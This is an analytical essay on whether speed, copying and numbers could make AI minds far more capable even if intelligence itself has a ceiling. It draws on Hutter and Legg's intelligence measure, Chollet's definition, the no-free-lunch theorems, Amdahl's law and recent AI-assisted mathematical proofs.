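Hutter examines an explosion of speed by imagining a virtual world of software minds, the insiders, watched by ordinary people, the outsiders. He first supposes that extra computing power speeds up the minds and their virtual surroundings together. The insiders would notice nothing, because everything around them would keep pace. If they could see our world, we would look slower to them "but not dumber". The outsiders could for a while record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind and eventually lose track. Hutter doubts that they could then still connect what they saw with intelligence. He adds that perfectly compressed information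 looks like random noise, so a very efficient society might look like noise too.

The outcome is different if only the minds speed up. Each mind then has longer to think about each piece of news, like the scientist's copies in their slow laboratories. Hutter expects such a mind to become more reflective and to decide better, and anyone who measured its decisions by an outside clock would call it more intelligent. He suspects that a mind can do only so much with limited information, but he is more confident of the converse, that a mind with limited computing power can use only so much information. The converse matters when only the surroundings speed up, which has the same effect as slowing the mind down. The mind's decisions are then better informed but less well thought out.

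The extra power could also run more minds at the old speed. No individual would exceed its old limit, but the larger society could produce more inventions per year. Hutter thinks that such a society, regarded as one organism, might undergo an intelligence explosion, though he isn't confident that it would. Ant colonies seem cleverer than single ants, but it isn't obvious how far this continues as colonies grow, and he sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more individuals take part.

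Hutter admits that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. Many AI programs are "anytime" algorithms, whose answers improve the longer they run, so a faster computer gets a better answer by the same deadline. With unlimited computing power, some would reach the best possible answer on simple, well-defined problems, but on more realistic problems, where the program has to learn, their answers tend to level off before that. Once answers have levelled off, a faster mind would still reach the same answer sooner and could go on to the next problem.

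Hutter writes that if intelligence has an upper bound, then minds that have reached it "can only differ by speed and available information to process". This would be true of perfect chess players, and it is already true of anyone who has mastered tic-tac-toe.

### A score that counts turns

The real world has no perfect strategy that anyone can write down, so a claim that intelligence is bounded there needs a definition of intelligence. In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed this as a number, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

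Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here an agent π is a rule that picks each action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is any world that gives the agent observations and rewards and that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. An agent's intelligence is therefore its average reward across all computable environments, with simple ones counting much more than complicated ones.

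The weights add up to no more than 1, and no agent can earn more than 1 in any environment, so no score can exceed 1. AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run, has the highest score. Even AIXI can't perform perfectly in every environment, because it doesn't know at the start which one it is in, and an action that works well in one may be disastrous in another. Real agents can approach its score but never reach it. Hutter observes that a bound of this kind seems at face value to make an intelligence explosion impossible.

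A toy version with three environments, weighted 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, shows that speed doesn't affect the score. Suppose the scientist from the opening example earns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 in them. Her score is 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.70. A copy of her that makes the same choices a hundred times faster also scores 0.70. In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and then the agent acts again. V adds up the rewards from each turn, and the formula has no term for how long a turn takes. The environment doesn't change until the agent acts, whereas the real-time events in Egan's exception continue while the agent is thinking.

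Speed can still affect the score if it changes the moves. Suppose the fast copy uses its extra speed to think a hundred times longer before each turn, and now earns 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. Its score rises to 0.775. A million copies that conferred before every move would count as a single agent and might gain in the same way. Such gains can't raise a score above AIXI's, because no rule for choosing moves does better on this average. The theorem therefore caps how well any mind plays its turns, including a fast mind or a committee. It doesn't limit how many turns the mind gets through in a year, or how many different worlds its copies can work in at once.

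It also doesn't show how close people are to the ceiling. Hutter doubts that we are already close to the best achievable at reaching our goals, but he cannot rule it out.

A bounded score also doesn't guarantee bounded consequences. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which ones survived, as split seconds decide races. Whether the score is bounded also depends on the scale. An agent's intelligence *I* can't exceed 1, but 1/(1 − *I*) grows without limit as *I* approaches 1, rising from 100 to 1,000 as *I* goes from 0.99 to 0.999. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible. On either scale, the score doesn't measure how much practical difference the last hundredth of *I* would make.

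### How little experience a mind needs

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measures something else. He objects to judging intelligence by skill at particular tasks, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that would serve for other things too. A chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, the definition is a ratio:

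*intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalisation) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)*

The average covers a stated range of tasks, and the difficulty of generalisation reflects how much a task differs from what the system has met before. A system scores well if it becomes good at unfamiliar tasks from little starting knowledge and few examples. Chollet bases the definition on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, so experience is measured as an amount of information rather than in hours. Chollet discusses efficiency in the use of computation, time and energy separately, in a short section after the main definition. If two students reach the same skill from the same starting knowledge and the same thousand examples, they are equally intelligent under the main definition, even if one took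 an afternoon and the other a decade.

Chollet's objection that extra training can produce skill without greater intelligence favours fast minds. If a person needs 1,000 examples to master a task and a machine needs 10,000 but works through them a hundred times faster, the machine will master it in a tenth of the time. By Chollet's definition, the machine is less intelligent, yet it will be more skilled for most of the time the person spends learning. AlphaGo Zero did much the same in Go. Where examples are scarce, however, the learning efficiency that Chollet measures matters most.

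He also maintains that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself a test of learning many new skills. On this view, a machine could outperform everyone at every existing job without being more intelligent than anyone, so a ceiling on intelligence in this sense would not limit what machines can do.

### The rounder ball

A later post by Chollet places people near a ceiling, which the 2019 definition doesn't do. Towell, who quotes the post, reports that Chollet sees intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value, not a quantity like height that can always increase. Raising it is like "making the ball rounder", and once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further improvement hardly matters. For instance, if people already extracted 80% of what an ideal learner could from each observation, a perfect mind would learn only a quarter more.

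Towell's evidence for Chollet's view is that people score about 85% on ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples. This score doesn't show how close people are to the ideal, because nobody knows how few examples an ideal learner would need. Chollet built ARC around assumptions about the world that were as close as possible to the ones people are born with. That makes the comparison between people and machines fair, but it also means people should do unusually well on the test. Towell accepts that people are near the optimum in sample efficiency but denies that this makes them near-optimal in general.

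According to Towell, Chollet counts processing speed, working memory and recall as advantages that machines will have in addition to the ratio. Chollet therefore agrees with Egan's critics that a mind could be far ahead of us without being much more intelligent. He considers this less important than they do, because he thinks these advantages are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". Towell thinks a notebook cannot stand in for working memory, but this is disputed.

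The claim is doubtful for speed as well. A calculator makes arithmetic fast, but its owner still decides at her own pace what to calculate and what to make of the answer. Amdahl's law applies here too. If tools did nine-tenths of a researcher's thinking instantly, she would be only ten times faster until she let them take over some of the remaining tenth. Hutter similarly concludes that a brain wired directly to a computer could keep gaining power, but all the gains would be in the artificial part, and the biological brain would end up superfluous. As for numbers, no tool gives a scientist a second copy of herself. If the tool is a million AI scientists, she has access to their speed only as an employer has access to the work of her staff.

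A 2026 version of the view would replace "superintelligence" with "super-equipped intelligence". It defines intelligence as the ability to resolve incoherence under constraints and holds that there are exactly eight ways of doing this. Once a mind uses all eight as well as possible, extra speed, memory and copies let it do more of the same, because there is no ninth way to discover. No derivation is given for the list, and doubters are left to come up with a ninth. Even a complete list wouldn't establish how well people use the eight ways, just as a chess player can know every legal move without knowing how far she is from perfect play. The proposal includes a warning that a machine with ordinary faults could do damage on the scale of a civilisation if it acted at electronic speed and had enough authority.

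### Billions of minds already

None of this shows that speed and numbers are worth having. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a LessWrong collection of objections and replies, includes an objection from the physicist David Deutsch, who sees no reason to single out AI as a mould-breaking technology when we already have billions of humans. The reply is that speed, copying and shared goals "alone are transformative", but no argument is given for this.

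A better answer to Deutsch, though a partial one, is that most of those billions are not scientists. A country that wants a million more physicists has to wait a couple of decades for them to grow up and qualify, whereas copies of a trained physicist would not need those years. Deutsch still has a point, because the world has added a great many minds without becoming unrecognisable each time. A proponent of the collective route has to explain why the next million would do more.

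The computer engineer Jeff Hawkins, quoted in the same collection, argues that even a fast machine would need time to become an expert, because expertise depends on training and experience in a particular field. The reply in the collection is that a machine spread across the internet could learn through billions of sub-agents at once and share what each had learned with all the others almost immediately. That would work well for lessons that agents can learn in parallel, but adding agents would not shorten a test that takes ten years.

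To make the case in a particular field, then, someone who believes that only quality is capped needs to know how much of the work consists of waiting for events in the world and how many of the copies' ideas would be new. Neither figure follows from a definition of intelligence.

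## What the no-free-lunch theorems say about speed and numbers

Chollet cites a no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence does not exist. If the theorem ruled out general minds, it would also rule out fast and copied ones. The two main theorems of this kind cover searching for a good option and learning from examples, and neither measures performance against time.

### The search theorem

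The search theorem comes from *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), by Wolpert and Macready, two researchers then at IBM. Imagine a chemist looking for the strongest glue in a large but finite set of candidates. An objective function *f* gives each candidate a score, and evaluating a candidate means finding out its score. A search method *a* is a rule that looks at the candidates tried so far, with their scores, and picks an untried one to evaluate next. After *m* evaluations it has produced a list *d* of *m* scores. For any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂, and for every possible list *d*,

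Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over all possible objective functions f

Here P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method *a* produces the list *d* when it makes *m* evaluations of *f*. Since the sums are equal for every list, any measure of success that depends only on the scores found, such as the best score, has the same average for both methods.

To see why, suppose three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible fillings. Opening one box reveals a 1 for four of the fillings, opening two does so for six, and opening all three does so for seven. The choice of boxes doesn't change these counts, even if the first result decides which box to open next. When every filling counts equally, the opened boxes give no clue about the others, so a clever search order doesn't help, but opening more boxes does.

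The theorem compares methods after the same number of evaluations. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations, so testing a candidate twice counts once, and they say their results do not cover "wall clock time". They did not prove that a chemist who tests ten glues a day will do as well as one who tests a thousand.

To see how much the extra tests help, suppose that the scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *m* scores is below *x* only if all of them are, which has probability *x*^*m*, so the expected best score is *m*/(*m* + 1). Wolpert and Macready derive the corresponding formula for searches that look for the lowest value, and offer it as a benchmark. They think there is little reason to call a method suited to its problem if it improves no faster than this.

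| Evaluations (*m*) | Expected best score | Chance of finding a score in the top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 63% |

Within each row of the table, all methods have the same expected score, and that score rises with the number of evaluations. The gains soon become tiny, and going from 100 evaluations to 10,000 adds less than 0.01. Even so, a gain that small can matter, depending on what the searcher needs. If only one glue in 10,000 is strong enough to hold an aircraft together, the same increase in evaluations turns almost certain failure into probable success.

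How much speed helps therefore depends on what an evaluation consists of. If it is a computation, such as a simulation of the glue, a mind running a hundred times faster, with computers sped up equally, can make 10,000 evaluations in the time a person needs for 100. If it is a physical trial that takes a day, one laboratory completes 365 a year however fast or numerous its staff are, and raising *m* would require more laboratories.

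The theorem also removes an advantage that speed usually has over numbers. A fast mind can use each result to choose its next test, but when results give no clues, a thousand tests run at once are as useful as a thousand run in sequence, provided the copies don't repeat one another's tests. If they all followed the same fixed rule without dividing up the candidates, they would all test the same glues, and adding copies would not increase the number of distinct evaluations.

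*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical study of ways to combine problem-solvers, contains a result that seems to contradict this. Averaged uniformly over all problems with a given set of answers, no way of organising solvers is more reliable than the solvers are on their own. The results differ because a team searching for glue gets a true score from each test and can keep the best candidate, whereas extra calls to the solvers in *Odds Law* bring only more answers, which are no better than guesses over all possible problems.

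Outside that average, *Odds Law* allows large gains. Majority voting, for example, improves accuracy if each solver is right more than half the time. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. At 50% each, the vote is no better than one person's guess, and at 40% the majority is right only 2% of the time.

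### The learning theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the corresponding theorem about learning. A learner sees some cases with the right answers and must guess the answers to cases it has not seen. For any two learners *A* and *B* and any set of training examples *d*,

E(C | d, A) = E(C | d, B)

where E(C | d, A) is the error rate *C* that learner *A* can expect on the unseen cases, averaged over every way the world could assign answers to them.

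Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tasted six kinds and disliked them all. Each of the two untasted kinds could be good or bad, so there are four possibilities. Any prediction about the two kinds is entirely right in one of the four, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. If the four are equally likely, every prediction has an expected error of one half.

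If all possible rules are equally likely, further thought about the same data is useless. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, imagine an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these three observations, and each of the 19 possible answers for 0 has an equal share of them. Most people would guess that the rule turns 0 into 0, but that answer is no more likely than the other 18. A mind that thought about the problem for a million years would still have one chance in 19 of being right, and so would a million minds that pooled their ideas.

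Wolpert's theorem treats a learner only as a mapping from data to conclusions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that programs that differ greatly in efficiency can carry out the same mapping. So, as with Legg and Hutter's score, speed alone makes no difference, and a committee that issues one joint conclusion counts as a single learner.

More observations help even in this setting, because the theorem covers only unseen cases. The taster knows the answer for six of the eight kinds of oatmeal and can expect to guess one of the other two correctly, for a total of seven. Tasting a seventh kind raises the expected total to seven and a half. Fast or numerous tasters who tried more kinds would know more, even if they only memorised the answers.

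The learning theorem doesn't support a ceiling near the human level. Such a ceiling would be a limit that people have nearly reached and machines can't pass, but the theorem puts every learner at the level of chance when results are averaged over all possible worlds. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert describes two scientists with the same set of favourite methods. One uses whichever method has best predicted data that it was not trained on, and the other uses whichever has predicted them worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the second scientist does as well as the first, and a trained chemist does no better than someone tossing a coin. If the theorem showed that machines will never learn better than people, it would also show that people never learn anything.

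### Worlds with patterns

Both results depend on giving every possible world equal weight. In the reply to Chollet that MIRI published, Yudkowsky shows what changes without that assumption. Someone has to predict the flips of a coin that may be biased. One predictor always puts the probability of heads at 73%. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which after *M* heads and *N* tails puts it at

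(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule gives a chance of heads of 1/2 before the first flip, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the fixed guess of 73% is perfect, but Laplace's rule is nearly as good within a couple of hundred flips. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the fixed guess never improves, while Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 8% after seven heads in 100 flips. A predictor who considered all sequences equally likely would still say 50-50 after a thousand heads in a row.

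Because Laplace's rule is general, it predicts some sequences worse than constant 50-50 guessing does, as the theorem requires, but only slightly. Suppose a fair coin gives 500 heads in 1,000 flips. If each 50-50 prediction loses one bit, always predicting 50-50 loses 1,000 bits in total, while Laplace's rule loses about 1,005.

Laplace's rule also misses some patterns. If heads and tails alternate, its prediction stays near 50-50, while a person soon sees the pattern. Yudkowsky therefore ranks the fixed guess, Laplace's rule and the human mind in increasing order of generality. At the top he puts Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer can run. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The ranking is informal, but it gives "more general than a human" a reasonable meaning in any world where patterns tend to continue.

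Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for such patterns in real data. Data contain a pattern if a program shorter than the data can reproduce them. At most one in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, so an average over all strings is almost entirely an average over noise. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the correct labels of several image and table datasets, and the labels shrank far more than random ones could. They also rearranged tables about subjects such as flight delays into pictures and gave them to networks designed for vision, which still learned rules that held for new cases although the tables had no visual structure. They conclude that data from very different fields tend towards simplicity, which allows one learner to work in many of them.

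The search theorem also holds only under a strict condition, which Igel and Toussaint summarise in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*: all the problems in a set must be equally likely, and shuffling which candidate gets which score must always produce another problem in the set. With the three boxes, only 15 of the 255 possible sets of fillings pass the shuffling test. With eight boxes, 511 pass out of about 10^77. Igel and Toussaint think that practical sets of problems are unlikely to pass. For instance, glues with similar recipes tend to have similar strengths, and shuffling the scores would destroy that pattern. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025), which is about designing search algorithms automatically, also says that no algorithm is best for all problems, but that some should do better on problems with a known structure. For learning, *Overfitting has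 a limitation* (2025) shows that the amount of data needed can be far smaller than the number of possible inputs if a few kinds of input turn up most of the time.

Wolpert and Macready themselves wrote that the problems people actually face certainly do not come from a uniform distribution. Wolpert regards the uniform average as a mathematical tool. He argues that patterns help only the methods that match them, and that nobody can prove by logic alone that their favourite method does. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that anyone who assumes a uniform distribution has to justify that assumption too.

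Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past success can't settle the matter, because working out which methods tend to succeed is itself a learning problem. They imagine a population in which each creature is born with a fixed rule for turning one number into another, and every possible rule is equally common. Each day the creatures are given a new number, and those that respond wrongly die. After three days the survivors have a perfect record, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution avoided this problem because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones, so life began with a bias towards simplicity.

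We can compare the three routes without settling any of this. Copies of a scientist's mind fit the world as well as the original does, and running them faster doesn't change that fit. So if the theorem doesn't prevent the scientist from learning, it doesn't prevent her copies from learning either, at any speed.

In a world with patterns, more thought about the same data can also improve predictions. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that the same data can look random to one observer and orderly to another with more computing power. A pseudorandom generator, for example, turns a short secret number called a seed into a long stream of apparent coin flips. Someone who can try every seed can find the right one and predict the rest of the stream. The gain may be modest, though. If no method is better than trying seeds, someone with a hundred million times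 as much computing power can search seeds only 26 bits longer.

Prediction also has an outer limit. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that only a predictor with built-in extra information about the data can substantially outperform a form of Solomonoff induction that has access to all of an observer's background knowledge. No program can create that information from nothing, so a mind that lacks the evidence is in the same position as Kelly's physicists without a collider.

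### Specialists and generalists

Kelly's belief in trade-offs is a maxim of engineering, though it sounds like a no-free-lunch theorem. He writes, "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." He expects a mind that does everything to resemble a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably and none as well as the proper tool. According to *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), people in machine learning often cite Wolpert's 1996 theorem for the idea that one model can't be best at everything. The theorem actually shows that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions, so Kelly's maxim needs its own evidence.

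Towell overstates the theorem in the opposite direction. He says it guarantees that human minds are poorly suited to problems they didn't evolve to solve. The theorem guarantees only that a mind that beats chance on some problems does worse than chance on others, and those others may all come from patternless worlds that nobody will ever encounter. Towell has better evidence in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins from thousands of simultaneous interactions, which biologists had failed to do for decades. But AlphaFold is specialized, so Kelly could cite it too.

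A blog post, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, answers Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who developed the same idea. It accepts that there are no free lunches but denies that trade-offs must keep a machine near the human level. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on little energy and handle group politics, and a machine could give all that up for better reasoning. Hoel pictures mental abilities as sliders, where raising one lowers most of the others. The post replies that people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others too. It adds that a machine might switch between styles of thought, so that a trade-off between memory and creativity, for example, would hold at any one moment but not over a whole day. These replies leave open the possibility of higher-quality minds, though nobody knows how much reasoning power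 a brain would gain by giving up its other duties.

The post also notes that a speed superintelligence avoids Hoel's objection, because a fast copy of a scientist keeps the same balance of abilities. Kelly's maxim would limit the copy's speed only if running faster meant giving up some ability, but faster hardware instead requires more chips and electricity.

The maxim also doesn't count against a collective made of specialists, as Kelly's comparison with industrial machines suggests. The group has to know whom to ask, but that may be easy. Suppose it gives every member the same 10,000 test questions, typical of the work to come, and picks the one with the fewest errors. A standard bound that Goldblum and colleagues use implies, with 95% confidence, that in a group of 1,000 the chosen member's true error rate is at most 2.2 percentage points above its error rate on the test. In a group of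 a million, it is at most 2.9 points above.

Choosing people by their record assumes that past success predicts future success. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, and observes that there are as many possible worlds in which Smith's past success predicts failure as worlds in which it predicts more success. But human employers make the same assumption, so the group is at no disadvantage compared with them.

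The scientist's copies could become the specialists. At a hundred times her speed, a copy could fit ten years of study into about five weeks, if learning the subject didn't involve waiting for anything. Each copy could take a different field, while she has time for only one or two. If her talents were poorly suited to some fields, her copies in those fields would be mediocre, and the group would also need copies of other people.

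Kelly's maxim applies more strongly to problems that need several kinds of expertise in one mind. A chemist may fail to notice that her result answers a question in geology, and a geologist who has never seen the result can't ask her about it. According to the post, Kelly and Hoel both consider integrating separate abilities the most demanding part of intelligence. A group of specialists still has to do this, because its members have to learn enough about one another's work to know what is worth passing on.

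## How much speed gains when experiments take their own time

According to *Superintelligence 6*, Kelly's objection to fast minds is that slower processes will soon limit progress. How soon depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for cultures to grow and parts to arrive. If the researchers thought a thousand times faster, the nine years would shrink to just over three days, but the waiting would still take a year. They would finish in about a tenth of the time, and infinitely fast thought would save only about three more days.

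Amdahl's law covers this case too, with waiting as the part of the job that doesn't speed up. Let *p* be the thinking share, the fraction of the project's duration that goes on thought, and let *s* be the number of times faster the thinking becomes. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − *p* is the waiting, which stays the same, and *p*/*s* is what remains of the thinking.

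| Thinking share | Thought 10 times faster | 100 times | 1,000 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If a person would spend half of a project waiting for experiments, thinking ten times faster already gives nearly all the speedup that faster thinking can provide. If waiting would take 90% of the time, a mind a hundred times faster than a person gains little by becoming faster still, and would do better to look for ways to shorten the wait.

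In a passage that Milan quotes, Bostrom says that an emulation running a million times faster than a person could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. That speedup applies only to the thinking part of a project. If a person would spend 99% of a project's time thinking, the millionfold mind would finish it 100 times faster than the person, and a thousandfold mind would finish it 91 times faster. Bostrom's ten-thousandfold emulation could order a replacement for the falling teacup before it landed, but if the shop delivered the next day, the wait would feel like 27 years to the emulation.

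In most fields, waiting for experiments would probably hold back a fast mind long before the physical limits on computing speed did. Sandberg (2018) finds in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that those limits are still far off.

### Researchers who think a thousand times faster

In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers sped up a thousandfold might progress 50 times faster. For that to be true, thinking would have to take about 98% of their time at normal speed, leaving only 2% for waiting on anything, including their computers. That seems too little waiting for a field that relies on long computer runs.

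He also guesses that computers a thousand times as fast would give at most a fivefold gain, which makes the figure stranger. By the same formula, a fivefold gain means that computing takes 80% of the time. Thinking can't take 98% of a project if computing takes 80%, unless the two happen at the same time, and then speeding up only one of them would help even less.

Both guesses can be right if the researchers change how they work. Yudkowsky expects fast researchers to choose less ambitious experiments that finish sooner and need less computing power, and researchers with faster computers could presumably do the reverse. The 98% is therefore the share that would produce a 50-fold gain if everyone kept working in the same way, not an estimate of how AI researchers spend their time now. The guess of 50 depends heavily on how far small experiments can replace large ones.

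### Time as a supply of successive steps

Yudkowsky had treated speed at greater length four years earlier, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The paper describes time as a resource that allows events to happen one after another, and calls it "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and someone had to discover electricity before anyone could invent the transistor. Yudkowsky sees a long series of such steps as the main difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first.

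Computers can fit far more successive steps into a day than brains can. A human neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred successive steps, though billions of neurons may be working in parallel. A processor from 2013 could carry out about 100 trillion steps in a day. A conversation with one remark every five seconds for the past 150,000 years would contain about a trillion remarks. Yudkowsky admits that a processor's step is much simpler than a remark, so the comparison shows how much room there is for fast thought, not how fast a machine would think. He also considers that the first advanced AI might need so many computers to think at a reasonable pace that nobody could easily speed it up, but he is unsure how likely that is.

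He then considers fast minds that depend on slow instruments. High-energy physics has to wait for particle accelerators, and much of astronomy for space telescopes. If all astronomers thought twice as fast, he suggests, they would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. He puts theoretical mathematics at the other extreme, since it doesn't have to wait for instruments.

For the fields in between, Yudkowsky suggests checking whether the laboratory closes at night. Physicists and astronomers schedule every minute of their most expensive equipment. Most laboratories, though, shut down so that the researchers can sleep, and he concludes that brains limit them more than instruments do.

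The test shows less than he supposes. A laboratory that works 40 hours a week leaves its instruments idle for the other 128. Researchers who never slept could use them about four times as much, but the instruments would then be running day and night, and thinking faster would gain no more instrument time. An experiment may also be progressing while the laboratory is closed, since cells keep growing in the incubator after everyone goes home.

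Yudkowsky's better reply is that people would build faster instruments if they had a reason to. There is little point in a robot arm that works a thousand times faster than the scientist directing it. Once instruments become the bottleneck, spending on them brings a higher return, so a sensible organisation will shift money to them. He concedes that building instruments is slow compared with rewriting a program, so a fast AI might be held up for a while, but he does not expect the delay to look long from outside. He pictures the AI as a "high-speed human civilization trapped in a box with slow Internet access", whose members would put much of their effort into finding quicker ways to affect the world.

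By then he no longer believed, as he had at 17, that ever faster chips would drive improvements in AI. He expected more from better algorithms, partly because a new generation of chips requires a new factory.

### Ways to spend less time waiting

The share of research time spent thinking depends on how a team works, so a mind with plenty of thinking to spare can change it. If a project requires ten experiments in a row, each taking nine weeks to plan and interpret and one week to run, a human team needs 100 weeks. A team that thinks a thousand times faster needs just over ten weeks, nearly all of it spent waiting for experiments to run.

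The fast team could put ten times as much thought into each experiment. If better planning let it run four experiments instead of ten, it would finish in four weeks and two or three days, about 23 times as fast as the human team. If none of the experiments depended on the others and the team had ten sets of equipment, it could run all ten in the same week and finish about 92 times as fast as the human team.

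Extra equipment can also save time when later tests depend on earlier ones. Suppose a chemist wants to find the highest temperature a compound can withstand, out of a thousand possible settings, and each test takes a day. She can test the middle setting, discard half the range, and repeat, which takes ten tests and ten days. Or she can test about 30 evenly spaced settings on the first day and about 30 more on the second, in the gap where the compound began to fail. That takes two days but six times as many tests. With a thousand ovens, she could test every setting in one day. But she could not find out in a day whether the compound lasts ten years, however many ovens she had.

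A fast mind could also work on mathematics while it waits for a week-long experiment, so it would waste little of its own time, but the experiment would finish no sooner. The result would be many new theorems but few additional results from drug trials.

*Superintelligence 5* notes Bostrom's suggestion that a fast mind could be very small or live in a virtual world. Shorter limbs can move back and forth more often, roughly in inverse proportion to their length. The economist Robin Hanson develops the idea in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulations. By the limb-length rule, a mind a thousand times faster than a person's would suit a body a thousandth as tall, or a little under two millimetres. To such a mind, its arms would seem to move at a normal pace.

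A tiny body would shorten the time spent handling things, such as moving a sample or turning a valve. Some natural processes are also faster on a small scale. The time a chemical takes to spread through still liquid grows with the square of the distance, so it spreads through a drop a tenth as wide in a hundredth of the time. But using a smaller robot to tend a cell does not make the cell divide sooner. A virtual body avoids all these delays only if a computer can simulate the thing under study accurately enough.

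Distance would also matter more. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, and a mind running a million times faster than a person would experience that as more than 18 hours. Minds that fast would have to run close together to hold a conversation.

### Mathematics and codebreaking

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that a grid is close to the best way to arrange points in a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements with noticeably more such pairs. OpenAI (2026) did not say in its announcement how many hours or agents the disproof took, but it did measure how often its models succeeded with different amounts of computing. In the OpenAI Podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, one of the researchers said that the success rate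 approached 50% when the model had a long time to think. On this problem, more thinking led to better results without any experiments.

According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom said that to find the answer, a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, bet against Erdős, think of moving it into a distant branch of number theory, and know that branch well. Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" as well as wide knowledge. Speed gives a mind something like patience, because it can do months of human work on an unpromising idea in very little time. Speed alone doesn't provide the knowledge or the idea of combining two distant fields.

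Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Alpöge's timeline of the advances that led to the proof, which starts with an OpenAI result on 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general version. Those 41 days are calendar time, not machine hours, and they include the work of a human mathematician who chose the approach.

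Anthropic did publish such figures for an earlier result on the same function. In August, a research version of Claude raised the proportion of the function's zeros known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Its first 650 ideas all failed. A staff member who was not a mathematician told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. If all of them worked the whole time, they did about 90 days of work for a single agent. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, or very roughly 23 million words. Typing that much at 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take more than three years.

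An OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old statement about networks. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the prompt told the model to use as many as 64 agents in parallel and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. The proof was short and needed few new ideas. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suggests that a problem's reputation for difficulty can keep people from spending time on it, so easy solutions go unnoticed. If he is right, the model's success came more from spending longer on a neglected problem than from better reasoning.

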